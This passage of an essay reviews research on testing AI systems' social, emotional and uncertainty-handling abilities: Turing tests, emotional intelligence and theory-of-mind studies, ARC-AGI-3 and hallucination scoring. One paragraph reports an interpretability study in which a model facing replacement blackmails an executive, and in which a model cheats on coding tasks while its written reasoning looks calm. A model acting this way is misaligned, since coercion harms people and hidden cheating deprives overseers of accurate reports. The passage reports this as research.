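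The large sample makes it unlikely that *c* was a fluke of the first study, but several of the researchers had a stake in the answer, and pooling studies doesn't remove flaws the studies share. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, accept the general factor and its link with social sensitivity without discussing these criticisms. The effect of social sensitivity was also modest from the start, with a correlation of 0.26, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation between groups.

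A correlation can't show that social sensitivity makes groups perform better, either. In a simulation, researchers can add an ability and see what changes. Kaufmann and colleagues did this with two simple agents looking for food on a circular track of 60 cells. The pair did better when the agents could infer each other's beliefs, and aligning their goals helped too. The agents are far simpler than people, so this shows only that such an effect is possible.

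The group studies give evaluators a reason to test an AI assistant as part of a team and to score the whole team's results. They don't justify assuming that an assistant with a high score on the eyes test would help the team. The evidence for this is not conclusive even for people, and an assistant could also dominate the discussion.

### Whether the same abilities go together in machines

The correlations in this research come from people, whose brains develop in similar ways, in bodies with similar needs, and among other people. The pattern can differ in other species. In 2010 Herrmann and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the scores of the same chimpanzees and children. Both species had a factor for spatial tasks. The chimpanzees had one other factor, which covered both physical and social tasks, while the children had a separate factor for each. If the structure of abilities differs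 between two closely related species, there is no reason to expect a computer program to have the human structure.

In 2024, Gilles Gignac and David Ilić looked for such a structure in AI systems by applying factor analysis to the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. The tests covered fluid reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. The scores correlated positively, and the analysis yielded a strong general factor, much as it does in people. Specialist knowledge and reading and writing, which are separate abilities in the CHC model, formed a single narrower factor. Models with more *parameters*, the internal settings that training adjusts, tended to score higher on the general factor, though the gains shrank as size increased.

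An earlier analysis, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues in 2023, had a different result. They examined 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The choice of models and tests evidently affects the result, as it does in research on people. Also, 29 models is a small sample for factor analysis.

Even the strong general factor may have a different cause from the human one. A developer who builds a larger model and trains it on more text usually improves many abilities at once, so the scores would correlate even if nothing inside the model connected those abilities. Many published models are also modified copies of others, which makes 591 models less varied than 591 people. The sample contained only language models. Adding chess programs and programs that predict protein shapes would weaken the correlations, because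 a program can play chess very well without being able to read.

People rely on such correlations all the time. Someone who hires an accountant for her exam results can reasonably expect her to understand a colleague who says "Fine" in a flat voice. The exam didn't test that, but people who can pass it nearly always have some ordinary social understanding. Nobody knows how far the same inference holds for a machine. The CHC model can still serve as a checklist of abilities to test, and some researchers use it that way to score progress towards AGI, but the loadings from human studies can't replace the tests.

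Gignac and Ilić's study included no emotional or social abilities, so their general factor doesn't show whether a model that does well at mathematics will also understand people. Evaluators have to give the same models both kinds of test to find out.

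## Tests of AI systems on emotional and social tasks

Turing's imitation game requires social skill in typed conversation, and modern judges pay a lot of attention to that skill. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had 284 undergraduates and online workers play the version in which an interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

Each interrogator exchanged messages on a split screen with two witnesses at once, a person and an AI system, who both tried to seem human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose the one who seemed human and gave a reason. The AI systems were three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3.1) and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The researchers included ELIZA to check that interrogators could tell a weak system from a person.

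The language models' basic instructions were to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a later round of 15-minute games, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

| System | Instructions | Length of game | Games in which the interrogator took it for the person |
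|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Basic | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | Persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 15 minutes | 17% |

When the model had a persona, interrogators could not reliably pick out the person, and they judged GPT-4.5 to be the human, over the real person, in nearly three games out of four. If they had guessed at random, they would have chosen the machine half the time.

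Whether a system passes depends on the pass mark, which Jones and Bergen set at 50 per cent. Turing forecast only that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. If that figure is the pass mark, GPT-4.5 passed even without the persona, because interrogators were right in 64 per cent of those games.

Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, which counts against French's prediction that people could identify a machine because it had not lived as they do. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from text full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. The most accurate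 interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions.

If "simulating intelligence" means imitating intelligent behaviour, these results are a success, at least for short conversations between strangers. They are weaker evidence of intelligence, because the persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without improving its reasoning. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a machine can't win by superficial tricks alone when it has to seem more human than a real person. But the people in the study had no persona to follow, and Jones and Bergen accept that people given one might have done as well. A perfect imitation would also win only half its games, whereas GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent, so it evidently matched the interrogators' idea of a person better than actual people did.

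Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a person. A machine may have to hide what it knows to pass, so using the imitation game to measure intelligence would in effect penalize knowledge. The game is more useful for testing whether a system could pose as a person, which matters to anyone worried about fraud.

### Emotional intelligence tests written for people

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five multiple-choice tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people. The lowest-scoring model, Gemini, averaged 76 per cent.

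| Test | What the test-taker does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Names the likely emotion, or its cause | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Names two emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Picks the most effective action for someone upset | 78% | 52% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Picks two thoughts to have when upset at work | 86% | 56% |
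| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | Picks what to do when a colleague or client is upset | 75% | 45% |

In one question from the first test, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses what Alfonso most likely feels: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer key comes from appraisal theory, according to which each emotion results from a particular way of judging a situation. Relief fits best because it follows the end of something bad. Hope requires an uncertain future, but the supervisor has already gone. Regret requires a choice that Alfonso made himself. Joy follows the arrival of something good, and sadness follows the loss of something good.

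A model could reach this answer by the same steps, or because the texts it learned from often mention relief when an unpleasant boss leaves. A tester could try to tell which by adding that the supervisor is leaving to run the whole division, which includes Alfonso's department. Alfonso would then no longer have reason to feel relieved, though the association in the texts would still suggest that answer.

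The human averages came from the tests' original validation studies, mostly of students, so the people and the models did not take the tests under the same conditions. The average also depends heavily on who takes the test. When Schlegel and colleagues gave a short form of the emotion management test to a newer sample, the average was 69 per cent instead of 52. The two versions didn't have all the same questions, but the comparison suggests that the models' lead on this test may be much smaller than it looks.

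The regulation test asks people to choose two thoughts from a list of four. Two of the four are helpful, and each helpful choice earns half a mark. Random guessing would therefore earn 50 per cent on average, and people scored only 56 per cent. The instructions also ask people what they *would* think, so someone who honestly admits to brooding loses marks even if they know that brooding doesn't help. A model has no such habit to admit, so part of its lead on this test comes from comparing its ability to identify helpful thoughts with what people tend to do.

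Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data, because the full question lists of three of the tests are freely available. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that language models could accurately recall items from widely used questionnaires and adjust their answers to reach a target score. But memorization probably doesn't explain all of Schlegel's results. The models' lead was just as large on the regulation test, whose questions are under copyright. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and people found them about as hard overall as the originals, with average scores of 63 and 62 per cent. Raters judged only 12 per cent of the new scenarios to be closely similar to an original.

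A high score on these tests is good evidence that a model knows what people usually feel and what usually helps, but much weaker evidence that the model will help anyone. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) objects that naming the right emotion doesn't show whether the resulting action would help or harm, and that such tests assume Western customs and allow only one turn. The scores may also depend on what other information the model is given. For *The Personalization Trap* (2025), researchers reran versions of two of the tests with information about the user in the model's memory. They had removed questions whose answers might reasonably depend on who was asking, but the memory still altered the models' emotional reasoning.

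### Newer tests that separate knowing from responding

Two studies from May 2026 tested whether models that recognise emotions well also respond to them well. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 480 items in English and Chinese and tested nine models on them. On the questions with right answers, GPT-5 came second in both languages, with 54 per cent in English and 63 per cent in Chinese. When judges compared the models' replies in emotional conversations, GPT-5 came eighth in English and last in Chinese. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, answered 47 per cent of the English questions correctly but came first in English conversation.

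In one conversation, a woman has prepared an anniversary dinner, but her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The Chinese model Doubao put into words the hurt that she had only implied. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then listed ways to raise the matter with him. Someone who wanted to be understood would prefer Doubao's reply, though GPT-5's might be more useful to someone who still had to face her husband.

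Every model did worse at recognising hidden emotions than obvious ones, and none got more than 38 per cent of the hidden ones right in English. The answer key may partly explain the low scores. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying why, and the junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labelled the feeling behind the question "grievance", while the key has "aversion" or "dissatisfaction", and people could easily disagree about which is right.

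*Granularity paradox*, a study of GPT-5, measured how much people disagree when labelling emotions. Five people used five lists of categories, and their agreement ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding GPT-5 as a sixth labeller barely changed the figure for four of the lists. For the fifth, GoEmotions, which has 27 emotions, agreement fell from 0.44 to 0.38. GPT-5 therefore seems to label broad emotions about as people do, but to differ from them on fine distinctions.

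*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations instead of invented stories. Eleven American adults had 200 conversations with language models on topics such as money and friendship. They marked how their mood changed, said what they wanted from each reply, and wrote the reply they would have liked best. Eleven models then predicted these judgements from the conversations.

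Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which of two replies the person preferred. It was right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But it came last at predicting the person's answers to yes-or-no questions about what a reply should do, where Mistral Large came first. Five of the eleven models, including GPT-5.4, produced rankings of the replies that had a slight negative correlation with the person's own. This test is more realistic than the one about Alfonso's supervisor because the right answer comes from the person who had the feeling. However, it covers the preferences of only eleven people, and 65 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how well a friend or a stranger would predict them.

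### The argument over theory of mind

In the usual test of theory of mind, a character has a false belief. In one version, Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, someone moves it to a green one while he is out, and the test-taker has to work out where he will look. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3.5 got 93 per cent of such tasks right. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) recounts that this is about the level of a nine-year-old.

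The computer scientist and psychologist Tomer Ullman replied within weeks by making small changes to the stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". If she can't see inside, she will believe it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it held chocolate. The model seemed to be following the pattern of a familiar test instead of working out what she could see.

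The final version of Kosinski's study, in 2024, addressed part of this objection. To get credit for a task, a model also had to answer correctly about matching stories in which the character's belief was true. Under this scoring, the same version of GPT-3.5 solved only 20 per cent of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-olds do. The earlier scoring had given GPT-3.5 credit for answers that it would also have given when they were wrong.

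In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) added the large human comparison that the argument had lacked. They tested 1,907 people in total, along with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and wrote new items so that the models couldn't rely on memory. People and models were all nearly perfect on standard false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, taking hints and explaining why characters say things they don't literally mean.

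GPT-4 did worse than people only on faux pas, remarks that hurt someone without the speaker realising it. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will get new ones. Lisa didn't know that the curtains were new, but when asked whether she did, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't make this clear. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time, so it had made the inference but avoided giving it as a definite answer.

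Llama 2 did better than people on the original question, apparently because it tended to assume that characters were ignorant, whatever the story. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that Llama 2 understood embarrassment better than GPT-4, but something closer to the reverse was true.

Strachan and colleagues also gave 757 people stories with Ullman's kind of change, and they failed on half of them. This weakens the claim that anyone with a theory of mind would find such changes trivial. People may still fail for a different reason than models do, such as skimming a story and missing the word "transparent". Even so, an altered test needs a human baseline as much as the original does.

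Later models have done well on harder theory of mind tests. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* tested chains of beliefs, such as what Ann thinks Ben wants Carol to know. GPT-4 performed at or slightly below the adult level overall, and better than adults on chains of six. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the performance of leading models as brittle under simple changes to the tasks. But the failures with transparent bags and new curtains involve models from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about systems in late 2026.

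Another kind of failure may last longer because it involves applying an inference, not just making one. For a 2024 test called SimpleToM, Yuling Gu and colleagues wrote short stories, including one where a shopper picks up a sealed can of mouldy crisps and walks to the till. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that she didn't know about the mould. But when asked what she would do next, it correctly predicted that she would pay only about half the time, and when asked whether paying had been reasonable, it was right in only about 15 per cent of cases.

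Ullman returned to the question in 2025 with Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa, arguing that researchers disagree about whether models have a theory of mind partly because some want models to match people's behaviour and others want them to match the computation behind it. These two standards correspond to the behaviour and process readings, and researchers can't settle which is right by writing better test stories.

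Researchers can, however, look for evidence of the process. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment on two fairly small models. The researchers trained *probes*, simple statistical tools that read information from a model's internal activity, and the probes could detect the character's belief separately from the true state of the story. Shifting the activity in the directions the probes had found changed the models' answers, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on. So at least some models represent a belief like Maxi's separately from the facts, and this affects their answers.

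### Games and role-play

Most tests still deal with understanding people by observing them. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 176 publications on systems that combine language models with video or sound to interpret people's behaviour. All the publications dealt with perceiving social signals and 95 per cent with reasoning about them, but only 42 per cent involved any interaction.

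Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual theory-of-mind tests are broken because a model can predict what others will do without adapting to it. For example, a model may correctly predict that its opponent at rock-paper-scissors will always play rock, and then fail to play paper, which would win.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested adaptation with two repeated games. In the first, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The test-taker always plays the employee and does best by guessing what the employer will do. The employer is a program that takes into account how the employee would expect it to behave.

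With plain instructions, GPT-4.1 shirked in about 95 per cent of rounds and earned much less than people. When the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing, it worked in nearly half the rounds and did as well as people. GPT-5 matched people without that instruction. The instruction also improved the earnings of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though its predictions were worse than chance, so some of the gain may have come from varying its choices, which makes a player harder to exploit, rather than from understanding the opponent.

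The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication. The simplest did not try to predict the player, and the most sophisticated allowed for the player's attempts to predict it. GPT-5 did better than people at every level. Its results improved as the programs became more sophisticated, while people's got slightly worse. But people had only three seconds for each choice, and GPT-5 had no time limit. The programs also followed fixed rules, so a player could win by working them out. An opponent that changes its methods after losing, like Humphrey's rival ape, would be a harder test.

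In 2023 Xuhui Zhou, Hao Zhu and colleagues introduced SOTOPIA, in which two agents play characters with private goals that may only partly conflict, such as a seller who wants a high price and a buyer who wants a low one. A judge rates each agent on whether it achieved its goal and on six other things, including the relationship with the other character, keeping secrets and following social rules. On the hardest scenarios, GPT-4 achieved its goals less well than people did and used many more words.

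Follow-up work in 2024 found two ways such tests can mislead. When a single model wrote both sides of a conversation, the characters reached their goals more easily because the model had access to what both were trying to achieve. Separate agents had to work out each other's goals, as real negotiators do, and did worse. The group also trained a small model on successful conversations until GPT-4, acting as judge, rated it close to itself at achieving goals. Human raters gave the small model lower scores than GPT-4 did, so people need to check the results when developers train a system to score well with an automatic judge.

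### Ratings of empathy

Another way to test emotional ability is to have people rate the empathy of replies. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 195 medical questions that physicians had already answered on an online forum. Health professionals who did not know the source of each answer rated 45 per cent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against 5 per cent of the physicians'. Schlegel and colleagues cite the result as a sign of what models can do. But ChatGPT's answers were about four times as long, and the physicians were volunteers writing hurriedly to strangers in their spare time, so the study does not show how ChatGPT compares with the most empathetic reply a physician could write.

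A single empathy rating can also hide differences between the parts of empathy. *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs* of young people with melanoma examined ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. All three scored higher for understanding and trust than for emotional responsiveness.

People rate replies differently depending on whether they think a human or an AI wrote them. In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that people who had described a difficult situation felt more heard after a reply from an AI system than after one from another person, but felt less heard if they thought the reply came from AI. Matan Rubin and colleagues found a similar effect in nine studies with 6,282 people, published in 2025. All the replies came from AI, but people rated them as more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as written by a human.

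The penalty doesn't always cancel the advantage. Also in 2025, Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that people rated AI's replies to other people's troubles as more compassionate than those of trained crisis workers, even when they knew which were which. The source may have mattered less to the raters because the replies were meant for somebody else. Similarly, people in Mathur and colleagues' survey were far more willing for socially intelligent agents to exist for others than to use them themselves.

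The lower ratings reflect more than prejudice. A friend's sympathy is valuable partly because the friend chose to spend time on it, so it matters to a reader that no one did. An evaluator interested only in the wording should hide the source, but one measuring how much a reply will comfort a user should reveal it, because users will know the source when a system discloses that it is a machine.

### Emotion concepts inside a language model

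All these tests judge what a system does. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic instead looked for emotion-like states inside the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories for each word in which a character felt that emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and extracted a characteristic pattern for each emotion.

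The patterns also appeared outside the stories, in situations that fitted the emotions. When a user described taking a painkiller, for example, the pattern for fear became stronger and the one for calm became weaker as the researchers raised the stated dose to a dangerous level.

The researchers then strengthened or weakened particular patterns while the model worked, a technique called *steering*. In one test scenario, the model was an office assistant that learned that it was about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail the executive and, in other tests, to cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. Strengthening the pattern for calm made blackmail less likely. Because changing the patterns changed what the model did, they are part of the cause of its behaviour.

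This is good evidence for states that serve some of the functions of an emotion. Like the mechanisms Simon had in mind, they change a system's priorities when its circumstances change. They are not evidence of feeling, and the researchers did not present them as such. A model that learns to predict human writing needs to represent fear, because frightened people write and act differently from calm ones. The same patterns appear when the model writes about a character's fear, just as a novelist can work out what a terrified character would do without being terrified. Steering shows how a pattern affects the model's behavior, but leaves open whether the model experiences anything.

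The patterns could still help a tester notice problems that a model's tone doesn't reveal. In some of the programming tasks, the model with heightened desperation cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and orderly.

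## Tests of AI systems that must act without full information

The question about Alfonso's supervisor includes all the information needed to answer it, and one of its five answers is right. Its writers had already decided which facts mattered, collected them and made sure that an answer existed, so a system could get thousands of such questions right without coping with any uncertainty.

A mechanic with a rattling car has to decide what to look at first and work out whether the owner wants a lasting repair or just wants to get home tonight. If she replaces a bracket and the car still rattles, she has to give up her first explanation. She may also need to ask when the noise started, or admit that she doesn't know what is causing it. A test of how an AI system copes with uncertainty should therefore check whether it can explore, infer the goal, revise its beliefs, and recognize when to ask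 or abstain.

### What the player sees in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests everything on that list except asking and abstaining. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. It consists of small video games, unlike Chollet's earlier ARC-AGI puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, explains the rules.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

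Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which object they control or what counts as winning. The designers also left out letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A language model is told little more than that it is playing a game, should try to win and must reply with an action. The first level of each game is easy enough for the player to learn the basics by trial and error, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

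The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If people need $h$ actions to complete a level and the system needs $a$, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap that allows only a small bonus for beating people. On a level that takes people 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15, so a system that matches people on four levels but never finishes the fifth scores 67 per cent.

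Counting actions penalises a system that tries everything until something works. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that a player may succeed by revising its ideas in response to evidence or just by continuing to search. The action count helps to separate the two, but not completely, because a system could consider thousands of possibilities between moves without adding to the count.

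Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means only that some people solved each game. The human baseline, $h$, is roughly the median among those who completed the level, which makes it harder to match because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

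### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

When the test came out, the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that scores rose quickly from July. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the foundation's November figures for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The standard set-up is the same for every model, while the adapted one uses the developer's own way of managing the model's memory.

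| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels in the adapted set-up and used about half as many actions on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

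In a separate trial, the foundation let the AI system write and run code while playing, and the records show how it learned. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols. Another program compared predictions with what happened, which can reveal when a belief needs revising.

These results further weaken Alison Gopnik's comparison of language models to a library, because the models won games whose rules they had to discover. The results also count against Hubert Dreyfus's view that a machine without a body can't tell what is relevant, because a player has to find the few squares that matter among 4,096.

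These tests don't refute another of Gopnik's points, that small children explore without a goal, whereas the models had the goal of winning. ARC-AGI-3 hides what counts as winning, but it doesn't test whether a system would explore without being asked to.

ARC Prize also says that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and that a perfect score doesn't prove that a system is AGI. A player that has worked out a game is in the kind of stable, well-defined world where Gerd Gigerenzer expects machines to do well. Evaluating his argument about changing conditions would require a different test, perhaps one in which a rule changed halfway through a level without warning.

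Practice is another possible explanation for the scores. The foundation believes that developers' models had seen much material like its earlier puzzles. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours without being told it. Developers could also train models on thousands of games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. The private games used for scoring have little in common with the public ones, which limits the benefit of such training but doesn't remove it. On Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, this practice should count against a system, but the score counts only the actions in the game.

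There is also some doubt about what the early, low scores measured, because people see a picture while the models receive the grid as numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance depends on perception, not planning. The foundation disagrees because even Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some games in the same format when researchers supplied a suitable strategy. This shows the model could read those games, but it may also have learned from the strategy what to look for.

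### Crediting the model or the whole system

A language model plays a game through other software, called a *harness*, which sends it each new grid, passes on its moves and controls what it retains from earlier turns. In July 2026 OpenAI found that the standard harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

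OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Zeng, Wang and colleagues then got 95.35 per cent from the same model on the same games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They also reran games on which the model scored below 80 and kept the better result, whereas the human testers were not given a second attempt.

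The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* applies this point to GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 in the other. The article is right that the higher score isn't a property of the model alone, but its headline overstates the harness's role. A similar change to GPT-5.6 Sol's memory raised its score to only 38.3 per cent, and on easier games, so most of the difference between the two models must come from the models themselves.

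Memory seems to matter more than long deliberation before each move. With its reasoning setting at "none", GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapted set-up, compared with 35.2 per cent in the standard one.

How much credit a model deserves depends on what the harness contributes. The adapted set-up provides memory but no advice about the games. The people who took the test could also remember their earlier thoughts, so this set-up is the fairer comparison with people. If a harness provides a method for solving the games, some of the credit belongs to the researchers who devised the method. One harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. Success with a strategy that works only on the kind of game its designers had in mind is weak evidence of general intelligence in the model.

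The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended the standard set-up because testing every model the same way makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The choice of set-up can change which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard set-up, but it has 97.72 per cent to GPT-6.2's 100 in ARC Prize's overall results, which evidently include other set-ups.

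A buyer needs the score of the whole AI system, because nobody uses a model without a harness. The whole system can also learn when the model inside it doesn't. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in the foundation's 2026 competition that never adjusted its model to the test games. Instead, it recorded confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files and consulted them as it played. It scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. By Pei Wang's definition, the model and its files together adapt.

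Wang's complaint about ignoring resources applies here too. GPT-6 Astra learned from fewer actions than people needed, but its score of 99.9 per cent cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried.

### Knowing when not to answer

A player who is unsure in ARC-AGI-3 can always try something, but in other settings a wrong answer can be worse than no answer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 because their legal research included cases that a language model had invented. Such inventions are called *hallucinations*.

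To determine when to withhold an answer, a system needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right. It is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its success rate, so that the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads is perfectly calibrated but can't predict the tosses better than chance.

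Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how people grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is 30 per cent confident of an answer. If it guesses, it earns 0.3 points on average:

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3$$

If it abstains, it earns 0, so a developer who wants a high score should train it to guess. Now suppose that each wrong answer costs 3 points. Guessing then earns

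$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$$

and abstaining is much better. In general, with a penalty of $k$, a model with confidence $p$ should answer only if $p - k(1-p)$ is greater than 0, which means that $p$ must be greater than $k/(1+k)$. A penalty of 3 makes answering worthwhile above 75 per cent confidence.

This scoring also exposes overconfidence. A model that estimates a 90 per cent chance of being right will answer, and if its real chance is 30 per cent, it will lose an average of 1.8 points per answer. The tester has to announce the penalty in advance, because the right level of caution depends on it. The size of the penalty should depend on the use, since a wrong answer does more harm in a pharmacy than in a quiz. A tester should also report how often a model abstains, because one that never answers scores 0 and could finish ahead of a useful model that answers slightly too readily.

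Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing tests are scored. They think extra tests for hallucination won't help much while the best-known rankings reward guessing. Even partial credit may not be enough to discourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes WildBench, which grades answers to real users on a ten-point scale. WildBench's guidelines suggest a lower mark for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor hallucinations.

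Calibration measures only part of a system's ability to cope with uncertainty. A tester can check it only over many answers, so it offers little guidance on the one-off decisions that Frank Knight classed as uncertain.

It also leaves out asking for help, which is often better than guessing or abstaining. A tester could allow questions but deduct a fraction of a point for each, because they take up someone's time. If asking one question, for a deduction of 0.2 points, raised a model's confidence from 30 to 95 per cent, the model would score 0.6 points on average, even with a 3-point penalty for errors. This would reward a model that asked the dishwasher's owner about the red buttons before giving instructions, but not one that asked about everything.

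Evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that these abilities don't necessarily go together. The model got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that it has a higher hallucination rate. Mowshowitz quotes a test of professional work in which it did far better than earlier models, partly because it asked for permission before acting, but also writes that working out what the user wants is "extremely hard" for it. Asking permission prevents some harm but doesn't help if the system has misunderstood the job. The complaint comes from users' experience, not a controlled test, but it is a reason not to treat finding the goal of a game as proof that a system can infer a person's goal.

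### Robots and the time it takes to think

The squares in ARC-AGI-3 stay still while a model thinks, but a model controlling a robot may have to deal with objects that keep moving, such as a ball on a tilted tray. In 2026 several groups began testing whether general language models could control robots directly. In one test, Ember-0 from the robotics company XDOF, a model controls a real two-armed robot. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), another Chinese report, describes the test's 16 tasks, each of which a model attempts 30 times.

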